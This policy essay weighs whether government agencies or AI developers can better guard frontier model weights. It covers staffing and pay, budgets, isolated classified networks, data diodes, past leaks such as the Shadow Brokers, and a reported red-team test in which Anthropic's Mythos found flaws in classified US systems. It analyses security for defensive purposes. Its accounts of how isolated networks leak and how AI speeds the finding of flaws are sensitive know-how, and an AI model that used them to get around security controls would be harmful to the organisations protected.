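Most federal office staff are on a common pay scale, which topped out at about $197,000 in 2026. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) launched a separate scheme for cybersecurity staff in 2021 to speed up hiring and bring pay closer to private salaries. DHS lists typical starting salaries of $123,600 to $207,500 on the scheme's track for people who manage security work. Its *Career Level Guide* adds 10 percent in the Washington area, which would raise the top of that range to about $228,000.

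Leading technology companies pay much more. In 2025 Anthropic advertised base salaries of roughly $300,000 to $400,000 for experienced security engineers, not counting any shares. A senior engineer's total pay at Google was around $400,000 that year, according to Levels.fyi, where employees report their own pay. The special scheme lets the government compete with ordinary employers but not with these two companies.

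The Homeland Security inspector general found in 2025 that CISA had spent about $138 million over five years on bonuses to retain cybersecurity staff, and that some of the money went to people whose jobs had little to do with cybersecurity. So part of the pay gap comes from how agencies use the money they have.

Hiring is also slow. GAO took about 103 days on average to fill its own most important posts in fiscal 2024 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *House Democrats want answers on what CISA lost in workforce cuts*). Most of those were not cybersecurity jobs, and many security posts also need a clearance, which can take months more. CISA was making nearly 200 job offers in June 2026 (Federal News Network, 2026, *CISA chief details hiring progress, AI BOD*), and in September about 250 of its prospective employees were waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting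 clearance, agency chief says*). A company that urgently needs an engineer can let one start before any government investigation finishes.

### What the companies put in

Microsoft has published the largest figure, saying in September 2024 that its company-wide security programme was using the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers, about 15 percent of its workforce. It started the programme in November 2023, after the theft of its signing key, and expanded it in 2024 after the Cyber Safety Review Board criticised its security culture. It also tied part of senior executives' pay to progress on security.

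Few agencies could move that many engineers to one problem. But the figure includes product engineers repairing products they had built, so it measures effort rather than the size of a security department. The programme was well under way in July 2025 when Chinese groups exploited the SharePoint flaw. A large effort can still miss a serious flaw in one product, especially in older software that customers run themselves.

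AI developers publish less about their security staffing. In its October 2024 safety policy, Anthropic wrote that it expected to need about 5 to 10 percent of its employees working on security or closely related tasks to meet the ASL-3 security standard. For a developer with 5,000 staff, that would mean 250 to 500 people. CISA has several times as many, but it serves about 100 civilian agencies and advises the operators of power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. The developer's team would defend one company, so it could know that company's systems far better.

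The share of staff who work on security is a weak guide to how well a developer protects its weights, though. "Closely related tasks" can be read broadly, and the same people may also have to protect customers' data, stop fraud and keep the service running, work that would not stop a spy from copying a model.

### Comparing the budgets

Spending figures look like an easy way to compare the two sides, but each covers something different.

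| Figure | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| White House request for civilian cybersecurity, fiscal 2025 | $13 billion for the year | Protection of civilian agencies, and programmes that help others |
| Staff on computer and security work at 23 civilian agencies, GAO (2025) | $9.3 billion a year for 63,934 employees | Many general computing jobs, but no equipment |
| Microsoft's pledge of August 2021 | $20 billion over five years | Its own security, and security features in products it sells |
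| Google's pledge of August 2021 | $10 billion over five years | Zero trust, the safety of suppliers' code, and free software that others use |

Microsoft's pledge averages $4 billion a year, or about $17,500 for each of its 228,000 employees. The federal request comes to about $8,500 for each of the 1.5 million civilian employees whom Pew Research Center counted outside the Pentagon at the end of 2024. Microsoft's figure is about twice as high, but much of the pledge was investment in products to sell, since its security products were already bringing in more than $20 billion a year by early 2023. There is no published figure for what Microsoft or Google spends on protecting its own secrets alone.

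The government's numbers are also unreliable. Eastgate Software's *US cybersecurity workforce data lacks accuracy GAO warns* gives GAO's totals as 4,151 contractors costing $5.2 billion a year. That would be about $1.25 million each, so the agencies must have left out most of the contractors or counted more than wages. Of the 23 agencies, 22 said their contractor data were partial or missing.

Michael LoSapio, the president's nominee to lead CISA, told senators in November that he did not "necessarily believe more money means more security". He had an obvious motive to avoid criticising the proposed cuts, but past break-ins partly support his view, because requiring a second proof of identity, which costs little, would probably have stopped the intruders at both Microsoft and OPM. Money matters more for the protections at the top of RAND's scale, such as shielded buildings and redesigned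 chips, where cheap precautions are not enough. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA budget bill would require agency to maintain 'sufficient' staffing levels* (2026) puts CISA's budget at $2.6 billion in that year's funding bill, down from about $3 billion. A single SL5 data centre could cost many times that.

### Skills that come from intelligence work

Defenders of the state can accept all these figures and still argue that it employs people whom companies cannot train. An NSA hacker may spend years breaking into the networks of foreign governments that are trying to keep the agency out. Company red teams must stay within the law and usually test a willing client for a few weeks. They can become excellent at finding software flaws, but they get little practice at staying hidden for a year.

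Government work also attracts people for reasons other than pay. The government's Tech Force programme hired nearly 500 private-sector engineers in less than a year, according to the White House. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*, citing Axios, quotes a former senior CISA official as saying of colleagues who had left, "I don't know anyone who wanted to leave." If that is right, many of them had been willing to work for less than a company would pay. But a sense of mission is easy to damage, and the same article reports that the government had reassigned some CISA staff to immigration enforcement.

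Many people with this training later work for companies. Steve Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, came from the FBI, and so did CJ Moses, who runs information security there. Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board in 2024, a few months after he stopped leading the NSA. People also move from companies to government. LoSapio was head of information security at the software company Palantir when the president nominated him.

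This gives companies some of the state's skill. A former NSA hacker can look at a developer's network and see which route a foreign service would probably take, and secrecy agreements do not prevent the use of that judgement. But former officials cannot pass on classified methods under those agreements, and they lose access to new intelligence when they leave. Their knowledge of a particular foreign service becomes outdated as that service changes its tools. A developer that hires them gains experienced defenders but still needs warnings from people who are watching the attackers now.

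Companies also depend on the government to keep training such people. Cuts at the NSA and CISA give companies a chance to hire experts cheaply for a year or two. If the agencies then train fewer newcomers, both government and companies will have fewer experts to hire. A developer that outbids the NSA for its best staff also weakens an agency whose help it may need.

### One unit for one asset

Workforce totals and average pay are weak evidence of how well an organization guards any one asset. An agency with thousands of vacancies could still assign its best team to protect a single set of model weights, and a company with a large security department might give that job to two overworked engineers.

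Such a unit can be small. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, and after leave and training one person covers perhaps 34, so each post needs about five people. Keeping four people on watch would take a staff of 20. Adding 20 engineers to maintain the defences and 20 people to attack them in tests makes 60. At $500,000 each for pay and overheads, they would cost $30 million a year, about 1 percent of CISA's budget. Leading developers and the government can both afford that. It is harder to find 60 people good enough to face a top state attacker, and one departure can hurt a small team badly. Greig (2026), in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*, mentions an official who was the driving force behind CISA's scheme for warning organisations about coming ransomware attacks, and who left after the cuts.

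The NSA has had a unit of this quality, Tailored Access Operations, founded in 1997, but its job is to break into the most difficult foreign targets rather than defend systems. Infobae's *La Agencia de Seguridad Nacional de Estados Unidos inicia una histórica reestructuración* (2026), a translation of a Washington Post article, reports that the agency dropped the unit's name in 2016 and spread its members among other departments. The agency's new director, General Joshua Rudd, re-formed the unit in 2026 and plans to give it considerably more money. One former official said that the 2016 reorganisation, which was meant to take two years, was still unfinished.

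The plan places the re-formed unit under the new head of global intelligence, while a different head will run cybersecurity, so the unit's hackers will work mainly on spying. Guarding an American company's weights would take them away from foreign targets, and the officials who want intelligence on those targets would object. After a crisis, a president could order them to do it anyway. Keeping them there through quiet years would be harder, because successful defense produces few visible results.

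The government has also struggled to lend experts between agencies. HSToday's *GAO: Federal Cyber Workforce Rotation Program Failed to Gain Broad Agency Adoption* reports that 634 employees had applied to a cybersecurity staff rotation scheme by May 2026 and agencies had approved eight. The government has in effect suspended the scheme. These exchanges were routine and did not respond to an urgent threat, but the low number of approvals suggests that managers rarely give up skilled people voluntarily.

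Government can do better when one organisation has a permanent duty and its own budget. Since the 1970s the Energy Department and its predecessor have kept a dedicated force of federal agents to escort nuclear weapons and materials on American roads. Guarding model weights would need a similar arrangement, which a team borrowed from the NSA would not have.

A company has an easier choice because it has fewer assets to protect, and its most valuable model may be worth more to it than everything else it owns. But its managers can move the security team to a product launch without telling anyone outside, and a rival can hire the team's members away. Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in 2026, which shows how readily a developer can revise self-imposed commitments. Federal rules already address a similar problem at nuclear power plants, where private companies employ the guards but must have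 at least ten armed responders available. A rule for AI developers could set a minimum size for the team that protects the weights, though an inspector can count guards much more easily than judge whether an engineer could stop a foreign intelligence service.

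## Classified systems and joint work between agencies and companies

The government keeps its most valuable secrets on separate networks, and advocates of a state role usually have these in mind when they say that the government guards secrets better. But companies build and run a large share of these networks, so it is hard to attribute a success or failure to one side alone.

### How a classified system works

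The Pentagon has a worldwide network called SIPRNet for information up to the level of Secret, and the intelligence agencies share another, JWICS, for Top Secret. Neither has an ordinary connection to the internet. The government encrypts their traffic with NSA-approved devices before sending it over long-distance cables, so sites on different continents can exchange files. Isolation keeps outsiders from contacting SIPRNet's machines, but the network still has hundreds of thousands of users.

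Isolated networks still need some data from outside, including software updates. This data can enter through a data diode, a link that works in only one direction. A transmitter on one side shines light down an optical fibre to a receiver on the other. The receiver has no light source, so even an intruder who controls every computer inside cannot send anything back through the link. This helps prevent theft, which requires getting data out. A diode does not stop a malicious program from arriving with the updates, and that can be enough for sabotage. The program that damaged Iran's isolated nuclear plant could work without any instructions from outside.

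Filters check the format and labels of outgoing files, or a few authorised people copy the files onto discs or drives. The computers are in soundproofed rooms with alarms that bring guards within minutes, and staff leave their phones outside. Technicians disable unneeded ports. An official must approve each new system in writing and accept the remaining risk.

An AI developer could copy most of this by training a model behind an inward diode and letting out only small files that a second person had checked. Like the enclaves in the draft SL5 standard, this setup would suit training and internal use but not a public service. It would also suit a model whose users are on the same isolated network, like the copy of o3 at Los Alamos.

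### What isolation costs

Isolation slows ordinary engineering. A programmer in a sealed room cannot look up an error message online, install a free software package, or finish a job from home. Approving a new system can take months. These delays would hinder an AI developer more than an analyst who reads reports.

Repairs are also harder. On 17 November 2026, the internal network that NSA staff use to store and share classified information went down. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* traces the failure to urgent repairs of flaws in PHP, a programming language used by roughly 70 percent of websites. The NSA, the FBI and CISA had publicly warned organisations on 21 October to install the fixes at once or switch off vulnerable systems. Almost four weeks later, the NSA's own repairs left some of its systems unable to restart properly. The agency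 staggered some staff's arrival times at headquarters, partly because officials feared the network could not cope with everyone logging in together.

The NSA called this a "temporary degradation" during routine maintenance and said its critical work had continued. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* that the network appeared to be working again by 20 November. At a House hearing described in CBS News' *"No indication" recent outages are related to coordinated cyberattacks, officials say*, the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that officials had no sign of outside attackers. A congressman pressed him to say plainly that internal upgrades were the cause and complained that he was avoiding the question.

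An isolated network can safely wait longer for a fix than a public website can, because most of the people who would exploit the flaw can't reach it. Isolation also lets old equipment stay in service for years, but that equipment is hard to keep running properly when many fixes arrive together. Senator Mark Warner, quoted in WOKV's *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns*, said AI now finds flaws so fast that the repairs strain "systems that weren't built to handle that pace of change". He was talking about companies as well as agencies.

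### Isolation on the record

William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, described the best-known infection of classified American networks in *Foreign Affairs* in 2010. It began in 2008, he wrote, when someone plugged an infected removable drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. A foreign intelligence agency had put the malicious program on the drive. The program spread undetected through classified and unclassified systems of US Central Command, which runs military operations in the region. Press reports blamed Russia. The Pentagon banned removable drives for more than a year and spent about 14 months cleaning up.

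Lynn wrote that the program could have sent data to servers under foreign control, but he did not say that it had. On a network without an internet connection, data can leave only through an unauthorised link or on a drive that somebody carries to a connected machine. So isolation failed to keep the program out, but it may have prevented a large theft.

But people with access have taken documents out in bulk. In early 2010, while the Pentagon was still dealing with the infected drives, Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of files from SIPRNet onto rewritable discs and gave them to WikiLeaks. The Pentagon had banned one kind of removable storage, but a junior soldier could still use another. Snowden and Schulte later took files from isolated networks too.

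After Snowden's leaks, the NSA, which advises others on security, started 40 projects to tighten its own controls and told Congress that it had completed 34. The Pentagon's inspector general checked seven of them for the 2016 report that found too many people still had special access. Techdirt's *Oversight Report Shows NSA Failed To Secure Its Systems* (2017), a critical account of that report, describes three of the seven as far from finished. The agency had not consistently locked the racks that held servers with highly classified data. It had lost the spreadsheet it used to count users with special access. It had not meaningfully cut the number of people allowed to move Top Secret data.

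Pentagon testers found similar weaknesses in weapons. A 2018 GAO review of test reports from 2012 to 2017 found that they had routinely discovered critical flaws in nearly all the weapon systems under development. One two-person team got into a system within an hour and controlled it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. One programme had fixed only one of the 20 flaws that earlier testers had reported. GAO warned that attackers could use removable drives and discs to reach weapons that have no internet connection.

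The same year, the Pentagon's inspector general visited five sites that hold technical secrets about missile defence. Three had left known flaws unrepaired, including one that dated from 1990. Both studies show that staff can treat a system's isolation as a reason to neglect other security measures, but neither measured how often a foreign intelligence service gets into an isolated system.

### The Shadow Brokers

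The Shadow Brokers began publishing the NSA's hacking tools in August 2016. Their April 2017 release included a tool for breaking into Windows computers. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. In May, hackers whom the American and British governments linked to North Korea used the tool to spread WannaCry, a program that disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Russian military hackers used the same tool in a more costly attack in June.

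The government has never explained how the tools got out. Reuters reported in September 2016 that investigators were examining whether an NSA operator had carelessly left them on an outside computer and Russian hackers had found them there. Harold Martin, a contractor, had taken vast amounts of secret material home over some twenty years and received a nine-year sentence, but prosecutors never accused him of supplying the Shadow Brokers. Nghia Hoang Pho, an NSA employee, also went to prison for keeping secret material at home. The security firm Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had been using versions of some of the tools before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec thought the Chinese group had probably copied the tools when the NSA used them in an attack.

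If an operator took the tools off the isolated network to use them and left them on an outside machine, the network still worked as intended. If an employee carried them home, the NSA's physical controls failed. If the Chinese group copied them from an attack, even perfect storage would not have helped.

A hacking tool has no value until someone runs it against another person's computer, and each use risks letting the target obtain the tool. A commercial model is also worth little if no one can use it, but customers receive only its answers, not its weights.

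### The Mythos test

On 11 June 2026 Senator Warner, the vice-chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, told a hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours." He said he had heard this from General Rudd, the NSA's director. If he meant it literally, one company's product got past the security measures that advocates of state security most admire.

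The official account is much narrower. In the Associated Press report *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, an unnamed US official describes a test in which Anthropic worked with the intelligence agencies. The official said the model identified certain flaws within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The test was part of Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to the model to find and fix weaknesses. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, calls it a red team exercise in which the agencies examined their own systems, and notes that nobody claims a real system was compromised.

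After the journalist Shashank Joshi quoted Warner's remark in The Economist, social media users turned it into a story that AI had hacked the NSA. According to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, Joshi later wrote that it would be a mistake to take the remark literally. He inferred that the result must have depended on other tools and "very particular conditions", and he regretted leaving out such caveats. The NSA has not said what the test found, how many systems it covered or what access the testers had at the start.

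Warner's version goes somewhat further than the official's, since breaking into a system is more than finding a flaw in it. The senator may have repeated a briefing loosely, or the official may have described only part of the results, but no published source settles the question.

On either version, the test does not show that an outsider can cross the gap around an isolated network, because the agencies ran it on their own systems and the testers did not need to cross the gap. A foreign service would first have to get software or a person inside, and then get information out.

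The test does suggest that there is a lot of weak software behind the gap. Classified systems run many of the same commercial products as everyone else. A foreign service could buy those products, search them for flaws with an AI model in its own laboratory, and prepare an attack before trying to get in. It may not need Mythos for this. More than 100 security specialists wrote to the Trump administration that Anthropic's models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They were arguing against restrictions on the models, and many of them use rival models at work.

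No company has published the results of a similar test on the systems that hold its own model weights, so the exercise does not show whether agencies or companies secure their assets better. It is a useful example of cooperation, because the agencies learned about their weaknesses from a company's product before an enemy exposed them.

### Companies inside the classified world

In 2013 the CIA hired Amazon to build it a private cloud in a deal worth about $600 million. Microsoft opened a cloud for Top Secret work in 2021, and in 2024 Google received approval to handle Top Secret data on an isolated version of its cloud. In 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to compete for up to $9 billion of work that includes classified systems. Under these deals the company supplies the machines, the software and staff with clearances, while the government sets the rules and inspects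 the result.

Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had installed GPT-4 on an isolated Top Secret cloud after 18 months of work. The model could read files there but did not learn from them, which prevented one team's secrets from turning up in another team's answers. Microsoft was therefore protecting OpenAI's weights under government rules on this cloud and under commercial rules elsewhere. The preparation took so long that OpenAI released a newer flagship, GPT-4o, in the same month.

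The nuclear weapons laboratories are an older example of joint work. The Energy Department owns the sites and the secrets, and contractors employ the scientists and run the work. Los Alamos has a poor security record. In 1999 investigators discovered that a scientist, Wen Ho Lee, had copied weapons codes from the classified part of the lab's computer system to the open part and onto tapes. The government hinted that he was a spy but never proved it. He pleaded guilty to one charge, and a judge apologised to him for the harsh conditions in which the government had held him before the plea. In 2000 two hard drives with secret weapons data went missing and were later found behind a photocopier. In 2006 police searching a trailer for drugs found classified documents that a subcontractor's employee had taken home.

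Unlike AI developers, the laboratories have an owner who can punish them. After the 2006 case, the Energy Department fined the University of California, which had managed Los Alamos, and the energy secretary forced out the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration. The department has changed the contractor at Los Alamos twice, in 2006 and 2018.

Dividing the work between contractors also caused problems at Y-12, a uranium plant in Tennessee. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters cut through its fences and reached the building that stores weapons-grade uranium. One contractor ran the plant and another supplied the guards. Cameras had been broken for months, and guards were so used to false alarms that they reacted slowly to a real one. Basic precautions failed even though the Energy Department had legal authority and armed guards, and nobody undervalued the dangerous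 material it was protecting.

### Help from the NSA

Google turned to the NSA soon after Aurora. The Washington Post reported in February 2010 that the two were arranging for the agency to help analyse the attack without seeing users' searches or email. This is weak evidence for either side, because the results are secret. When the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued for records, the NSA refused to confirm or deny that it had any, and an appeals court upheld the refusal in 2012. Google's account of its defences describes systems it built itself, though the NSA may also have given it valuable information about the attackers.

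A company that shows the NSA how its network is built is giving that information to an agency whose main job is interception. In October 2013 The Washington Post published documents from Snowden indicating that the NSA and its British counterpart were collecting data from cables between Google's data centres abroad. Google had already begun to encrypt that traffic and hurried to finish.

The NSA has published more about its work with defence suppliers. Its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, founded in 2020, offers them free services. One blocks a supplier's computers from contacting internet addresses that the agency knows to be malicious. Another scans the supplier's public-facing systems for flaws. The centre also shares information about hacking groups with specialists at large technology companies. None of this requires the supplier to give up control or hand over its secrets.

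These services are cheap to extend to an AI developer, and a filter that draws on secret intelligence could block addresses that no commercial list contains. Like any filter based on known signs of attack, though, it would miss an address that a top state attacker had set up for a single operation. Participation is voluntary, and only a small fraction of the Pentagon's more than 200,000 suppliers have enrolled. The filter would help against ordinary state hacking but fall far short of SL5.

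### Where joint work broke down

In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for almost a decade to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems. The rules required U.S. citizens or permanent residents to handle the sensitive data. Microsoft met this requirement by pairing the foreign engineers with American "digital escorts", who had clearances and typed the commands the engineers sent them. Many escorts knew far less about the software than the engineers they were supposed to watch, and one told ProPublica the escorts were trusting that the commands were not malicious.

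Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon systems that held sensitive but unclassified material, including data that directly supported military operations. The company said it had disclosed its practices to the government, and it stopped using engineers in China for Pentagon work within days of the arrangement becoming public. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a review. Nobody has published evidence that any of the engineers did harm.

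Both sides failed here. The company chose a cheap way to satisfy a rule, and the government kept accepting it without checking whether it worked. The escorts also show a limit of the two-person approval that people recommend for model weights, because a second person who approves a request without understanding it adds very little security.

The Cyber Safety Review Board suited this kind of problem because its members came from both government and companies. The Biden administration created it in 2022, modeling it partly on the body that investigates air crashes. It had no power to demand documents, yet it produced the detailed report on the stolen Microsoft key. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, saying it wanted to stop the misuse of resources. The Board never finished the investigation it was then conducting into how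 Chinese hackers had got into American phone companies.

Its dismissal removed the only body that had forced a company as large as Microsoft to take notice, if not to cooperate. A company can change its annual promises to a private board just as suddenly, but it can keep its own investigators when a new government takes office.

The government's dealings with Anthropic have also been erratic. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that more than 40 organisations had received Mythos, and that the NSA was using it but CISA, which protects civilian networks, was not. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do. The article does not explain who decided that CISA would go without it.

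By then the government had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist because the company would not let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026) repeats a New York Times report that the NSA had lost access to Mythos by late June as a result of the dispute. If that is right, a dispute about other uses of AI deprived the agency of a tool for finding flaws in its own classified systems, in the same month that Warner praised it. A developer that depended on NSA warnings for its security could lose them in a similar dispute.

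### What made joint rules work

American law already requires private firms in several industries to protect things whose loss would hurt other people. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), compared seven of these regimes (one of its lists includes an eighth, for cloud services) and drew on interviews with 17 people from government, AI and cybersecurity. It found that four things mattered in every case: a capable body in charge, clear requirements, checks, and penalties or rewards. Where one of them was weak, more firms failed to comply. Most of the failures in the study happened where the rules were good but there weren't enough people or powers to enforce them.

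| Regime | Who runs it | Weakness that RAND reports |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity grid | An industry body, with a federal regulator | While the rules were voluntary, some companies ignored them |
| Dangerous chemicals | CISA | No update to the cybersecurity guidance for over ten years; legal authority expired in 2023 |
| Health records | Department of Health and Human Services | Investigators fell by 30 percent from 2010 to 2023 while complaints rose |
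| Payment cards | An industry council | Some approved scanning tools missed known flaws, so insecure firms got certificates |
| Cloud services for agencies | General Services Administration | Slow approvals led some agencies to use unapproved services |

The electricity industry is the most instructive case. Companies share one grid, so one careless company endangers the rest. Their association wrote voluntary standards, could not make everyone follow them, and asked Congress for help. A 2005 law let the association impose penalties. Industry experts still write the rules, and a federal regulator approves them. This arrangement suits the incentive problem that IFP and Aschenbrenner describe, in which no AI company wants to slow down alone. One drawback is that the grid's rules omitted some precautions recommended by a leading standards body, according to a review.

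A firm that wants secret files from the Pentagon must protect them to the Pentagon's standards or lose both the files and the contract. Frontier AI developers own their weights, so the government can't threaten to take them back. To hold developers to similar security rules, the government would need either a new law or a contract that a developer badly wants.

Mitch and colleagues outline four options for securing developers' systems. Under the strictest, Congress would create a body in the Commerce Department that could set standards, send government testers to break into developers' systems, and suspend the operations of developers that failed. They rate this option highest for security, and it is the only one they describe as protecting against attacks by states. It would also burden companies most. Making security a condition of federal contracts would cover only developers that want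 the business, and rules that were too strict would drive them away. An industry certificate would probably be laxer still. They rate voluntary cooperation, which is roughly what exists now, lowest.

These ratings are the researchers' judgement. They say there is too little public data on the security of regulated firms to show which regime protects best. They also spoke to few current employees of AI companies, and several federal experts were reluctant to talk during the change of administration in early 2025. Sella Nevo advised on the research, so it does not independently confirm the earlier RAND and IFP work. Its most reliable finding, and its least surprising, is that an agency needs enough skilled staff to check what companies do. The cuts at CISA make this a serious objection to giving the job to any agency in its current state.

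RAND also recommends openness with the firms that must follow the rules. The government's recent work with AI developers has involved considerable secrecy. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret safety measures*, reported in August that lawmakers were attacking the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". Some secrecy is unavoidable because some measures would fail if attackers knew of them, but neither Congress nor outside specialists can tell whether a secret measure works.

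### Risks that the state adds

Government involvement usually gives more people access. In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The NSA has a leading part in the government's voluntary programme for testing models. This access may mean only querying a model on the company's machines, which adds some accounts to protect. It could also mean holding a copy of the weights, which would extend access to administrators, repair staff and contractors at another site.

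Putting a second copy of a model's weights on a classified system can raise the total risk of a leak even if the government guards its copy better than the company guards the original. Suppose the developer has a 5 percent chance each year of losing the weights, and the classified system has a 2 percent chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy leaks is 1 − (0.95 × 0.98), or about 6.9 percent. Government help would have to cut the developer's risk to about 3.1 percent to bring the total back to 5 percent. If the classified system had only a 0.5 percent chance of a leak, cutting the developer's risk to 4.5 percent would be enough. Nobody knows the real figures, but government advice that creates no second copy does not add this risk.

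The security of a partner's less restricted systems matters as much as that of its classified networks. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, written by a CSIS research intern, warns that isolated nuclear weapons networks are "not immune" to attack and that much of the laboratories' AI work takes place in less restricted systems around them. Data flowing between laboratories, universities and companies gives thieves more places to attack. An intruder looking for a company's AI secrets could also find nuclear secrets, and the government might mistake commercial spying for preparation for an attack on its weapons.

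According to the same article, this danger could deter some attackers, who would fear a much harsher response than for robbing a company. That is plausible, but the article gives no example of it happening. The 2025 SharePoint intrusions are weak evidence against it, since Chinese groups attacked the nuclear agency's office servers, although they may have been attacking every vulnerable server they could find.

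State involvement can also delay repairs. An agency may share a classified warning with the few people at a company who hold clearances, while the engineers who have to fix the problem cannot read it. Agencies also delay repairs when they keep flaws secret for spying, so an AI developer could be relying on a product that the agency advising it knows to be insecure. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the NSA had used the Windows flaw behind WannaCry for more than five years before it warned Microsoft. If it had warned Microsoft sooner, more organisations would have installed the fix before the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw became public.

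Careful design can avoid some of these risks. The NSA can test a model through a connection to the developer's servers without holding the weights. When an agency needs a model inside a classified system, the developer can supply an older or smaller one whose loss would matter less. Agencies can write warnings that omit how they learned of a threat and state only what to block or repair, so that an engineer without a clearance can act the same day. The government already does this in some public alerts, including October's warning about PHP.
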